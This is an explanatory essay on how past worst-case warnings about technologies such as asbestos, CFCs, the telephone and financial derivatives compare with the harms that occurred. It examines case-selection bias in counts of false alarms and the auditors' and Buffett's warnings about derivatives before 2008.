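# How imagined worst cases for new technologies compared with the harms that actually occurred

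## What it means to compare a worst case with what happened

When a new technology appears, some people usually describe the damage it might do. Critics, scientists and officials did so for the phonograph, the car and the bomber, and later for financial derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), chlorofluorocarbons or CFCs (gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) and the internet. Historians and forecasters compare such descriptions with the harm that followed, partly because the record seems relevant to how seriously to take warnings about today's new technologies, including artificial intelligence. Two popular readings of that record lead to opposite conclusions.

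### Two readings of the record

Some writers argue that fears of new technology are nearly always overblown. After years of reading old predictions of doom for his podcast, Pessimists Archive, Feifer (2018) concluded in *Why do we keep panicking over tech?* that the long-run impact is "almost never as bad as predicted". In 1906 the composer John Philip Sousa feared that children raised on the phonograph would grow up without soul or expression. A doctor warned in 1896 that cycling would displace women's wombs. *Historical predictions that technology would bring calamity have largely failed*, a scholarly piece by Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, makes a similar claim in its title. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor extends the argument to predictions that civilisation would end. People expected nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and the exhaustion of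 resources to end it, and it is still here.

The other reading is that the worst harms are the ones nobody took seriously. In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) wrote that "what you know cannot really hurt you." He argued that if people had expected the tsunami of December 2004, fewer of them would have lived on the exposed coasts and a warning system would have been in place. In City AM's article *Morgan Housel*, the finance writer similarly describes the biggest economic risk as "what no-one is talking about" and gives the coronavirus pandemic as an example.

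Both readings rest on chosen examples. Feifer's collection consists of "innovations now taken for granted", and a technology that did intolerable damage is unlikely to appear in it. Landau-Taylor lists CFCs and acid rain among the problems that industrial society has mostly solved, but governments ordered much of the work that solved them, so these cases are poor evidence that the original fears were exaggerated. Taleb picked events that took people by surprise, which leaves out every harm that people knew about and suffered anyway, such as the harm from asbestos. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling asbestos, among the consequences of unheeded warnings. Even the pandemic is a weak example of a surprise, because microbiology textbooks had warned of a pandemic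 twenty years earlier, as Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) point out in *False Dichotomy Alert*.

Official bodies choose examples too. The European Environment Agency's first volume on early warnings, published in 2001, contained only cases in which people had warned and nobody had acted. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that various writers had called needless regulation and accepted four as false alarms: the 1976 swine flu campaign in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. They judged about a third of the 88 to be real risks and found too little evidence to rule out harm in another third. The dispute over these figures is largely about definitions, since Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria in an earlier version of the count classed many highly uncertain risks as "real".

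### Worst cases, forecasts and warnings

A *worst case* is the most damaging outcome that a named person or body seriously described as possible, at a stated date. A *forecast* is a statement that an outcome will happen or has some probability of happening. A *warning* is a public statement that a technology may cause a stated harm, with or without a probability. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, makes a related distinction between forecasting, which puts a date on the most likely future, and foresight, which considers several plausible futures so that people can prepare for them. Most worst cases belong to foresight, but readers tend to treat them as forecasts.

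British emergency planning distinguishes worst cases from predictions. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a "reasonable worst-case scenario" as the worst plausible version of a risk, after planners exclude highly unlikely extremes. The UK Health Security Agency adds that its own scenarios "are not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". Planners score likelihood separately from impact. For a pandemic, they assume that up to half the population falls ill, rate the impact as catastrophic, and put the likelihood at 5 to 25% over five years.

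The government therefore thinks it 75 to 95% likely that this pandemic will not occur in the next five years. Suppose the true chance of it occurring is 10% in each five-year period, independently of the others. The chance of twenty years without it is then 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%, so twenty such years would not refute the worst case. A group of worst cases offers better evidence than one, though less than it might seem. If twenty unrelated worst cases each had a 10% chance, there would be about a 12% chance that none occurred. If each had a 1% chance, it would take about 300 of them to bring the chance that none occurred down to 5%, the usual threshold for a surprising result. Tetlock and colleagues report a sceptical view that nobody will know for centuries who judges the rarest catastrophes well, and that even then the evidence will come from a single run of history.

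This logic also protects bad forecasters. Landau-Taylor complains in Palladium that careful authors speak only of possible scenarios, so that nobody can ever prove them wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, quoted in *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, made the same point by joking that he can confidently forecast that aliens "may" attack the Earth tomorrow. The same piece describes a survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, in which most took "a real possibility" to mean anything from about 20% to 80%. When an author says only that something may happen, readers have no probability to check, but they can still check the author's account of the harm.

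Three further terms describe how warnings and harms can fail to match. A *false alarm* is a warning of a danger that good evidence later shows the technology did not pose. Disaster managers use the phrase more loosely. In PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), it covers any warned-of event that does not occur. That definition works for a storm, which either arrives when forecast or does not, but it can dismiss a warning about a technology too soon, because a real danger may be slow to cause harm or may have caused none so far only by luck. Hansen and Tickner count a case as a false alarm only if a government acted and there is at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the danger was absent. A *missed harm* is serious damage that nobody foresaw, or that somebody foresaw but those who could act discounted. A *misdirected forecast* predicts serious harm but names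 the wrong kind, victim or cause.

Forecasters who want to miss fewer harms must accept more false alarms. In illustrative figures from Tetlock and colleagues, skilled forecasters who want to catch half of the real dangers must also warn about 16% of the harmless cases. To catch 84% of the dangers, they must warn about 50% of the harmless cases, and to catch 99%, they must warn about 90%. If ten of a hundred new technologies will do serious harm, forecasters aiming to catch 99% of the dangers will issue about ten correct warnings and 81 false ones. A later historian could truthfully report that most of their fears were overblown, but their policy might still have been sensible if a missed harm does far more damage than a false alarm.

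### Six possible results

Once somebody has a worst case and a measurement of the harm, the comparison can come out in six ways.

| Result | What the comparison finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly right | The harm resembled the one described | People warned that asbestos endangered health, and it went on to kill on a very large scale |
| Too severe | The harm was smaller than described, or absent | In 1968 Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* foretold mass starvation and collapse within the 1970s |
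| Too mild | The harm was greater than described | Some chemicals that Rachel Carson warned about in the 1960s proved harmful at far lower concentrations |
| Misdirected | Serious harm came, of another kind or from another cause | A Princeton dean in the 1920s feared for the morals of young motorists; car exhaust later gave Los Angeles its smog |
| Prevented | People acted on the warning and the harm did not arrive | Governments phased out CFCs before the ozone loss that scientists feared |
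| Unresolved | The evidence cannot yet settle the matter | In 2013 Hansen and Tickner put brain tumours from long-term mobile phone use in this class |

The labels show how accurately a warning described the harm, regardless of how people responded. The warnings about asbestos were roughly right, but asbestos was also a missed harm because those who could have acted did not.

"Prevented" is the hardest result to establish because it depends on an estimate of what would have happened had people acted differently. Good management, an exaggerated fear or luck can all explain the same lack of harm. "Unresolved" also needs care, because it is easy to mistake a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer requires strong evidence before it will call a substance probably not carcinogenic to humans, and that it had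 given just one substance that rating.

### Size, kind, causal route and date

A single label can still leave out a lot, because people who describe a future harm usually make four claims about it. These are its size, its kind (what sort of damage, and to whom), its causal route (the steps by which the technology produces the damage) and its date.

Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told the House of Commons in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that air power would do more than any other force to cause this. Landau-Taylor credits forecasters of this school with predicting the right kind of harm, since air forces did bomb cities and kill civilians in large numbers. Baldwin greatly overestimated the size of the harm. He was partly right about its causal route, because bombers did wreck cities, but Landau-Taylor estimates that tanks, aircraft and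 other new weapons together caused probably less than a tenth of the war's deaths, while bullets and artillery shells caused most. Baldwin also expected the war to come later than it did. He thought that few of the colleagues around him would live to see another great war, but it began seven years later.

The four also matter for different purposes. People need to know the size of a danger to decide how much effort it deserves, and its causal route to decide what to do about it. The historian Erik van der Vleuten, whom USC Dornsife quotes, recalls that early refrigerators had latched doors, and that children playing hide-and-seek suffocated inside abandoned ones until engineers switched to doors that open with a push. If a critic had warned that refrigerators would kill children by leaking gas, the critic would have been right about the victims, but measures against leaks would not have prevented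 these deaths. Date affects whether people are still listening when the harm appears. Landau-Taylor estimates that the public loses interest in a predicted apocalypse after twenty or thirty years, which may be before a cancer that takes decades to develop appears.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A description of future harm is most useful before a technology spreads, which is also when people know least about it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in a 1980 book. In his statement of it, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, people can still control a technology at an early stage, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Firms have built factories and supply lines, workers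 have trained, and users have arranged their lives around the technology.

Collingridge also put the first half more strongly. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) reproduces a passage in which he says that social consequences "cannot be predicted early in the life of the technology". This means nobody can describe the harm at the outset, whereas the weaker version allows that somebody may describe it correctly but lack the evidence to justify the expense of acting.

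Anyone who wants to steer a technology while it is still easy to change has to reason from harms that have not happened. Early worst cases are therefore necessary, but they are unreliable because many effects depend on how people later build, sell and use the technology, which critics cannot yet observe.

Some early worst cases are less reliable than others. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, history refutes the extreme form of the dilemma, because industrial democracies have brought many technological risks under control, though often late. A new mechanism of harm makes prediction harder than any other kind of novelty does. A new type of engine may still emit familiar pollutants, and chemists can work out where those will go. Nearly all the contentious cases of the past half century involved a mechanism that scientists had only just identified,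 as with smog, acid rain and the effect of CFCs on ozone. Harms that depend on human behaviour, such as those of smartphones, are hard to predict for a different reason, because the people who will cause them have not yet made their choices. If this is right, early worst cases should be most accurate where the physical mechanism is already known, and should tend to be wrong about the kind of harm and how it comes about where the mechanism is new or behaviour decides the outcome.

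Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge wanted societies to keep their options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can correct, such as many small plants over a few enormous ones. He did not conclude that people should try harder to foresee everything. Genus and Stirling add that the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may concern a class of similar decisions, even when the technology at hand is poorly understood. Forecasters call such a class a *reference class*, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to help estimate how likely an outcome is. The *base rate* is the share of those cases that turned out a given way.

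### The order of the comparison

A base rate is only as good as the comparisons behind it, and the order of the steps in those comparisons affects the answer. Historians have to choose the cases before looking at the outcomes, or they may favor harmless technologies like the phonograph or harmful ones like asbestos to suit their views. They then need to find what each person actually said, when, and with what probability, because popular retellings drop the conditions that the original author attached. Next, they need to establish what harm occurred and examine the evidence that the technology caused it. They also have to estimate how much harm people averted by acting on the warning, since otherwise every successful warning will look like a false alarm. Only then does it make sense to ask whether forecasters err consistently in one direction, and whether the answer should change how anyone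 reads a worst case for AI.

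## Choosing which past warnings to count

In November 1959, days before Thanksgiving, a US cabinet secretary warned Americans that some cranberries carried a weedkiller that might cause cancer. Three later collections of past warnings include this episode but disagree about whether it was a false alarm. In *Fifty-six Years Ago This Month, Americans Panicked Over Cranberries*, the American Council on Science and Health, which campaigns against health fears it considers baseless, still ranked it first among unfounded scares. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University also judged it a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner put it among the cases the evidence cannot yet settle.

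The share of false alarms that each collector found depends heavily on the choice of cases, and less on disagreements about how to judge individual ones. Some collectors picked warnings that the public had argued over, while others picked warnings that critics thought exaggerated or harms that were already notorious. A few worked from lists that experts had drawn up beforehand.

### Warnings that caused public controversy

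In the 1970s Edward Lawless and his team found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had alarmed part of the public. They picked 45 for close study, intending them to be representative, but did not keep to firm criteria. They left out transport accidents, industrial fires, mining disasters and other workplace dangers.

In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Mazur went back to 31 of Lawless's cases, all health warnings from 1948 to 1971 on subjects such as fluoridation, the pesticide DDT, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. He wanted old cases because, he argued, scientists do reach agreement about a wide range of alleged hazards if they have enough time. According to Resources' review of the book, the verdicts on many of the cases had changed since Lawless published his account in 1977.

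Mazur judged 18 of the 31 warnings valid and the other 42% false alarms. He then looked for features that a newspaper reader could have noticed at the time. The most useful was the source, as warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. If scientists had supplied about half of the 31, more than three-quarters of their warnings would have been valid, against fewer than four in ten of the rest. Warnings also proved true more often when they appeared on their own than when other health scares were already in the news. The volume of coverage made no difference, and warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were valid about as often as those that got routine treatment.

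These are only odds, and both features would have counted against Rachel Carson's warning about DDT, arguably the most important of the 31 for environmental politics. Carson was a skilled writer with some scientific training, but she was not a researcher at a scientific institution. Her readers also still remembered the cranberry scare and the justified alarm over thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects.

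Mazur's collection contains both true and false warnings, so he could compare them, but it has only 31 cases. Even if these were a random sample of a much larger set of controversies, the share of false alarms in that set could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 59%. The sample was not random, because it included only warnings that made the news and so left out dangers that specialists discussed quietly. Lawless's team also excluded the workplace, where people first encountered several of the century's worst hazards, including asbestos. That exclusion probably raised the share of false alarms. Mazur also used the same 31 cases to find the features that distinguished true warnings from false ones, so someone would need to test those features on new cases before relying on them.

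A warning counted as valid if the threat to health was real, even if the damage was far smaller than the person who raised the alarm had described, so the classification is also of limited use for studying worst cases.

### Warnings that critics called overreactions

Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases of allegedly needless regulation by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a handful of books, including ACSH's booklet *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. As its title indicates, the booklet included only scares that ACSH considered unfounded.

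The two researchers call a case a *regulatory false positive* if a government acted and there is high confidence that the danger was absent. A ban, a label or a restriction counts as action, but a decision to do more research does not. The researchers borrowed their confidence scale from climate scientists. To judge the evidence, they consulted international bodies such as the World Health Organization first, then national agencies, and then journals. They usually rejected the claim of a false positive when expert panels disagreed.

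A count of the entries in their list gives these totals:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
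| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives are varied. In 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million of 200 million Americans had the injection before officials suspended the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came. The artificial sweetener saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but apparently by a mechanism that does not apply to people, so the warning labels that the United States required from 1977 proved unnecessary. The US Food and Drug Administration approved no further uses of food irradiation for most of two decades, although several expert committees later found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided to have extra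 maize planted in case a leaf blight returned.

Only two of the false positives involve a technology, because influenza and maize blight are diseases. The blight also doesn't fit the definition of a false positive well. Hansen and Tickner say the department correctly expected it to return, but the damage was much less than the year before. By the terms used for comparing worst cases, that forecast was too severe. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the influenza vaccination campaign was an overreaction given what scientists knew in 1976, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the decision was bad.

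The label "real risk" covers cases that vary just as much. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that acid rain had caused no known harm to most American forests but had damaged some highly sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir. Hansen and Tickner called the risk real because of that damage, even though predicting the death of the country's forests would have been badly wrong.

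### Recounting the 88 cases

Four in 88 is 4.5%, roughly a tenth of Mazur's figure. Much of the gap comes from counting a warning as a false positive only if a government acted on it. The MMR vaccine shows the effect of this rule. In 1998 a study of twelve children suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. Large studies then found none, and ten of the paper's thirteen authors withdrew their support for the finding. Meanwhile, British parents had become less willing to vaccinate their children. Health agencies never restricted the vaccine, so the case does not count as a regulatory false positive. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of regulation, but doing so leaves one of the clearest false alarms of recent decades out of the count of mistaken warnings.

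Anybody can apply other rules to the same list:

| Counting rule | False alarms | Cases counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner's own rule | 4 | 88 | 4.5% |
| Their rule, without the unresolved cases | 4 | 56 | 7.1% |
| Their false positives against real risks only | 4 | 32 | 12.5% |
| Unregulated alarms also count as false | 15 | 88 | 17.0% |
| The same, without the unresolved cases | 15 | 56 | 26.8% |
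| The same, against real risks only | 15 | 43 | 34.9% |
| Unregulated alarms and all unresolved cases count as false | 47 | 88 | 53.4% |
| Mazur's 31 controversies | 13 | 31 | 41.9% |

The rows that include unregulated alarms give upper limits for those eleven cases, because Hansen and Tickner used the label for alarms on which no government acted and did not establish in every case that the danger was absent. Even so, switching from the first rule to the seventh raises the share of false alarms about twelvefold, with no new facts about any of the hazards.

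In the row nearest to Mazur's method, which counts only false alarms and real risks, false alarms make up 35% of the total. If three of the 28 real risks were reclassified as false, the share would match his 42%. Cox gives reasons to think that some should be reclassified. He objects that the team treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. For example, he says the team took the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risks of dioxin were real.

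The near match is odd, though, because the 88 cases should contain a much higher share of false alarms. Someone had already called each of the 88 a false alarm, whereas Mazur's cases were controversies of every sort. Of the 28 cases they attribute to the ACSH booklet, Hansen and Tickner accepted only saccharin and food irradiation as false positives, classed six as real risks, and considered nine unresolved. Either the accusers were poor at identifying false alarms or Hansen and Tickner's verdicts were too strict, and we can't tell which from the totals.

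Hansen and Tickner conclude more broadly that false positives are "few and far between" compared with harms that governments failed to prevent. The 88 cases cannot support this, because they did not search for and count missed harms in the same way. Their method would also find few false positives even if most warnings were wrong. They describe regulators as slow and more anxious to avoid needless rules than to avoid harm. If so, most mistaken warnings never lead to regulation and are never eligible to be counted. In the original article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner go further and say that concern about false positives is not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities may act on a serious suspected danger before the evidence is complete. The count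 shows only that few of the best-known complaints about needless health and environmental rules meet a demanding standard of proof.

### Cases with a known ending

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains fourteen case studies, including X-rays, benzene, asbestos, CFCs and overfishing. The agency asked an expert on each hazard to date the first warnings, trace how people used or ignored them, and describe the costs. Every case was a missed harm, so the share of false alarms is zero by design. The editors knew this was lopsided and invited industry representatives to send examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but found none they considered suitable. At the time, edie reported that the millennium bug and the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea were possible later subjects.

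Hansen and Tickner's chapter filled this gap in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The volume explains that its editors chose subjects with advice from the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. They approached only authors who had already studied their case extensively. These authors know the history best, but they are unlikely to decide that a hazard they have studied for years was trivial. The other nine chapters in Hansen and Tickner's part of the book all concern missed harms.

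These volumes are good for studying the delay between warning and action. The agency dates the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898 and the first about CFCs to 1974, and could then trace what officials and companies did before action was taken. The preface concludes that a lack of political will mattered even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. A collection of disasters can support that kind of finding, because the finding concerns what happened after correct warnings.

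A study that starts from known disasters cannot show how much weight an early warning deserves. Suppose researchers take fourteen disasters and find a credible early warning for each. If people at the time issued another fourteen equally credible warnings that came to nothing, such warnings were right half the time. If they issued another 1,386, such warnings were right 1% of the time. The fourteen histories would be the same in either case. They also cannot show what distinguishes true warnings from false ones, because any feature the true warnings share may be just as common among the false ones.

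Researchers can also choose cases because nothing terrible happened. Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse examined five cases to ask why risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophes in the United States despite some close calls. Lowrance's review of their book quotes their admission that they had expected to find botched regulation and instead found "a surprisingly intelligent process". Their book portrays officials who coped, unlike the European volumes, which portray officials who reacted too late. Both portraits may be accurate, but a reader who saw only one would form a firm opinion of regulators based largely on which cases were selected. Without examples of the opposite outcome, that reader also could not separate skill from luck.

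People disagree about which warnings were about real disasters and which were overreactions. Ozone depletion, acid rain and PCBs (toxic industrial chemicals that persist in the environment) are among the European agency's fourteen missed harms. They are also among Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases, because some critic had called each an unnecessary scare.

Other collectors of warnings do not explain how they chose them. *Warnings*, by Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, tells the stories of people who foresaw disasters and also assesses some warnings whose outcome was still open. In a review, the blogger Bayesian Investor (2018) thought Clarke and Eddy were better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate, but was not convinced that they had explained how they did it. Without a stated rule, nobody else can repeat the selection to test whether it works.

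### Lists that experts made in advance

One way to avoid hindsight bias is to have experts write down their concerns, wait, and then check every item. Conservation scientists have done this on a small scale. Each year, in a procedure called *horizon scanning*, a panel picks fifteen developments that could affect wildlife and that conservationists know too little about. One motive, according to *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, was to avoid more surprises like the arrival of biofuels in North America and Europe.

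Sutherland, Clout and colleagues published the first list in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (2010). In *Ten years on* (2019), Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues traced all fifteen of its topics through the scientific literature and the news. They reported that five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three (20%) had not emerged.

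The panel fixed its list of topics before anyone knew the results, which is a great advantage because the topics that came to nothing stay in the count. A history of disasters would have left them out. But the 20% is not comparable with Mazur's 42%. Synthetic meat, for example, was on the list because it might matter, and its effects could be good for wildlife. The reviewers measured how prominent and influential each topic had become, not how much damage it had done. A topic that has not emerged after ten years may still do so. Eight of the nine reviewers had also helped write the original list, so they were largely judging their own choices.

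A list of topics is also easy to count as correct, because the panel did not forecast how large each effect would be. For example, the 2020 edition of a South African scan included the risk of diseases that pass from animals to people, and Covid-19 followed. This is a clear success on a count of topics, but *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* reports that the earlier panel had not considered how such a pandemic might affect conservation, the subject of the exercise. The paper describes the aim of scanning as wider preparedness rather than perfect prediction.

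When a serious harm appears, anyone can check whether experts had put it on a list made in advance. Unlike most other collections, such lists can therefore be used to estimate how often experts missed harms as well as how often their warnings came to nothing. BES-Net's *a horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* reports that the latest global list again has fifteen issues. At fifteen a year since 2010, the panels would have named about 255 topics, enough for rough estimates of both rates, though only for conservation.

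### One technology at a time

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his colleagues collected both hopeful and fearful predictions about the social effects of a single invention, the telephone, and compared them with what happened.

This design works well for comparing forecasters because they all faced the same technology and the same later history. If an engineer did better than a journalist, an easier subject can't be the reason. The design also includes the ordinary predictions that a collector of panics would leave out. If most people expected the telephone to be useful and harmless, a book of old fears would give the wrong impression of public opinion.

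A study of the telephone cannot provide a base rate for technologies in general. Predictions about the telephone are not independent tests, because one turn of events can make most of them right or wrong together. Pool also chose the telephone knowing that it had spread everywhere without catastrophe. In a similar study of asbestos, pessimists would probably look like the better forecasters. To learn whether pessimists do better in general, researchers would need to repeat the exercise on a set of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out.

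### A missing dataset

Nobody seems to have published such a collection for predictions of technological catastrophe. One writer asked several people who work on AI safety whether they knew of one, and found none. The writer then publicly asked for someone to build it, and thought the work was worth up to $20,000. The dataset would record whether each prediction came true, whether the people who gave the warning were also building the technology, and whether their argument could have withstood scrutiny at the time. With those details, a researcher could compare the fear that electricity would ruin society with physicists' fears about nuclear weapons, rather than counting them as two equal cases in a simple tally. Databases of AI incidents exist, but they record harms that have happened, so they cannot supply the forecasts.

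The work involved would depend mostly on the rule for choosing technologies. A defensible rule might be to include every technology that reached a certain share of households or factories in a given period, then search the same newspapers, journals and parliamentary records for warnings about each. The sample would include technologies that nobody warned about, because leaving them out would hide harms that nobody predicted. It would also include technologies that did obvious damage and were then abandoned, which a rule based on present-day use would exclude. Ideally, the people judging the harm would not know what anyone had forecast.

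No rule for choosing warnings can correct for the fact that if a technology had destroyed civilisation, nobody would be compiling the dataset. The absence of such an event from the record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. For lesser disasters the record is informative, provided that the entries describe the warnings correctly. Mazur, the ACSH, and Hansen and Tickner mostly sorted warnings by subject, such as cranberries or acid rain, but testing a worst case requires the wording and date of a particular statement, and any probability its author gave.

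## Establishing what was forecast at the time: financial derivatives

After a disaster, people tend to remember the parts of old warnings that fit it. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how the war had ended, not always truthfully. They rated that ending as more likely in advance than volunteers who hadn't been told an ending did.

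The 2008 financial crisis made several earlier critics of derivatives look prophetic. To judge how much they foresaw, it helps to read what they and their opponents published beforehand, starting with the General Accounting Office's 1994 report.

### Derivatives and credit default swaps

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of maize. A farmer can use one to fix the price of a crop before the harvest, and a speculator can use the same contract to bet on that price. Standard derivatives are traded on exchanges. Most of the warnings were about *over-the-counter* derivatives, which are private contracts between two firms.

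The usual measure of the market's size is the *notional amount*, the sum on which the parties calculate their payments. In an interest rate swap with a notional amount of $100 million, one firm might pay a fixed 5% a year while the other pays the market rate. If the market rate is 6%, the second firm owes the first a net $1 million for the year, and neither pays the other the $100 million.

A *credit default swap* works more like insurance. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to cover the loss if a particular borrower or bond defaults. The buyer does not have to own the bond. The notional amount of these swaps is much closer to the amount at risk, because a seller can lose most of it.

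Suppose a firm with $50 million of its own sells protection against default on ten bonds of $100 million each, for a fee of 1% a year, or $10 million in total. If one bond defaults and investors recover 60% of their money, the firm owes $40 million, so it can pay for one default but not two. If each bond has a 1% chance of defaulting in a year, independently of the others, the chance of two or more defaults is about 0.4%. But if a single event, such as a fall in house prices, would make all ten default together, there is a 1% chance that the firm will owe $400 million, eight times the money it started with.

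The seller can also run out of money before any bond defaults. Many contracts require it to give the buyer cash as security, called collateral, when the bonds lose value. If the market price of the ten bonds drops by 10%, the seller may have to find $100 million at once.

### The auditors' worst case of 1994

On 18 May 1994 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a study of derivatives that had taken about two years. GAO (1994) estimated that contracts with a notional amount of at least $12.1 trillion were outstanding worldwide at the end of 1992, but cautioned that the notional amount was not a meaningful measure of risk. Fourteen large American institutions stood to lose $114 billion, or 1.8% of the notional amount of their contracts, if the firms on the other side failed to pay.

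The auditors worried more about who held the contracts. Fifteen dealers handled much of the over-the-counter business in the United States, and they traded heavily with one another and with dealers abroad. Because the same few firms operated in several markets, the collapse or sudden withdrawal of one could lead to "a chain of market withdrawals, possible firm failures, and a systemic crisis". The auditors thought the government would probably step in to keep the financial system working, though not necessarily to save the dealer itself, and that taxpayers might have to pay. The next day, the head of the office told a House subcommittee that taxpayers might pay for or guarantee a bailout (Bowsher, 1994, *Financial Derivatives*).

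Federal officials examined banks that dealt in derivatives and required them to hold capital against losses, but no regulator examined or set capital requirements for the affiliates that securities firms and insurers used to deal in derivatives. Insurers' derivatives business doubled between 1990 and 1992, while banks' grew by 41%.

An appendix to the study lists the 15 dealers, including Lehman Brothers (then Shearson Lehman), Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and the insurer American International Group (AIG), all of which were later prominent in the 2008 financial crisis. The auditors did not single out AIG as dangerous. They included it because it was one of only three American insurers they could identify as derivatives dealers, and it ranked thirteenth of the 15, with less than 2% of their combined notional amount.

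The auditors described a worst case but did not forecast it, and they gave no probability, date or dollar figure for the crisis. They also reported that some regulators and market participants disagreed, saying that concentrated dealing did not mean concentrated risk and that links between firms made a crisis less likely. The auditors admitted that no evidence could settle the matter, because derivatives had not yet caused a crisis.

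The study also barely covered the contracts that mattered most in 2008. Contracts on interest rates and currencies made up 99% of the notional amount it counted, and it had no category for contracts on defaults. It excluded mortgage-backed securities, which pass borrowers' mortgage payments on to investors, because firms issue them to raise money rather than to transfer risk.

Dealers objected that the auditors had shown no increase in risk to the financial system. In American Banker's *GAO's calls for federal regulation of derivatives are unfounded*, Jerry Quinn of the Securities Industry Association complained that the auditors had ignored dealers' triple-A-rated subsidiaries, which had to meet tough capital standards to get that rating. An official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, answered that his agency would never rely on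 rating agencies for this because they do not examine or audit firms. Another regulator argued that securities firms and insurers did not need the same rules as banks because, unlike banks, they had no federal safety net. According to FX Markets' *GAO Derivatives Report Raises Concerns About Foreign Exchange Implications*, all the industry groups that responded opposed legislation.

GAO noted in later testimony that the legislation under discussion did not cover the affiliates of insurers and securities firms, which were the dealers with the weakest oversight. In a follow-up, *Financial Derivatives* (1996), GAO found that many of its concerns remained valid. Congress did not require federal regulation of all the major dealers in the years before the crisis. According to the official list of recommendations from GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994), voluntary action by securities dealers,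 "in the absence of any major market catastrophe", had replaced the urgency. Because the worst case had no date, a few years without a catastrophe were weak evidence against it.

### Born, Buffett and their critics

In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a paper asking whether over-the-counter derivatives needed new rules. The paper invited comments and did not commit the commission to any rule. According to The Seattle Times' 2003 article *Derivatives divide financial sages Greenspan, Buffet*, the industry defeated the effort with support from other regulators and from Alan Greenspan, chairman of the US Federal Reserve. In 2000 Congress removed the commission's authority over many of these contracts.

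In 2011, the blog New Economic Perspectives credited Born with a famous warning about the systemic risks of credit default swaps. Her 1998 paper dealt with private derivatives in general, so the blog's description makes her concern sound closer to the events of 2008 than the paper does. Born still deserves credit for asking the question when powerful colleagues wanted it dropped.

Warren Buffett, then head of the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, gave a more specific warning in his 2002 letter to shareholders, published in March 2003. He called derivatives "financial weapons of mass destruction" whose dangers were hidden for the moment but could be lethal. He explained that many contracts require a firm to hand over collateral as soon as a rating agency downgrades it. A firm already in trouble may then suddenly need a lot of cash, and trying to raise it may lead to further downgrades.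 Buffett added that a few dealers held much of the credit risk, and that trouble at one could quickly spread to the others.

Buffett had some experience of the derivatives business because Berkshire had bought General Re, the smallest of the fifteen dealers the auditors had studied. Berkshire was closing General Re's derivatives unit, which he expected to take many years.

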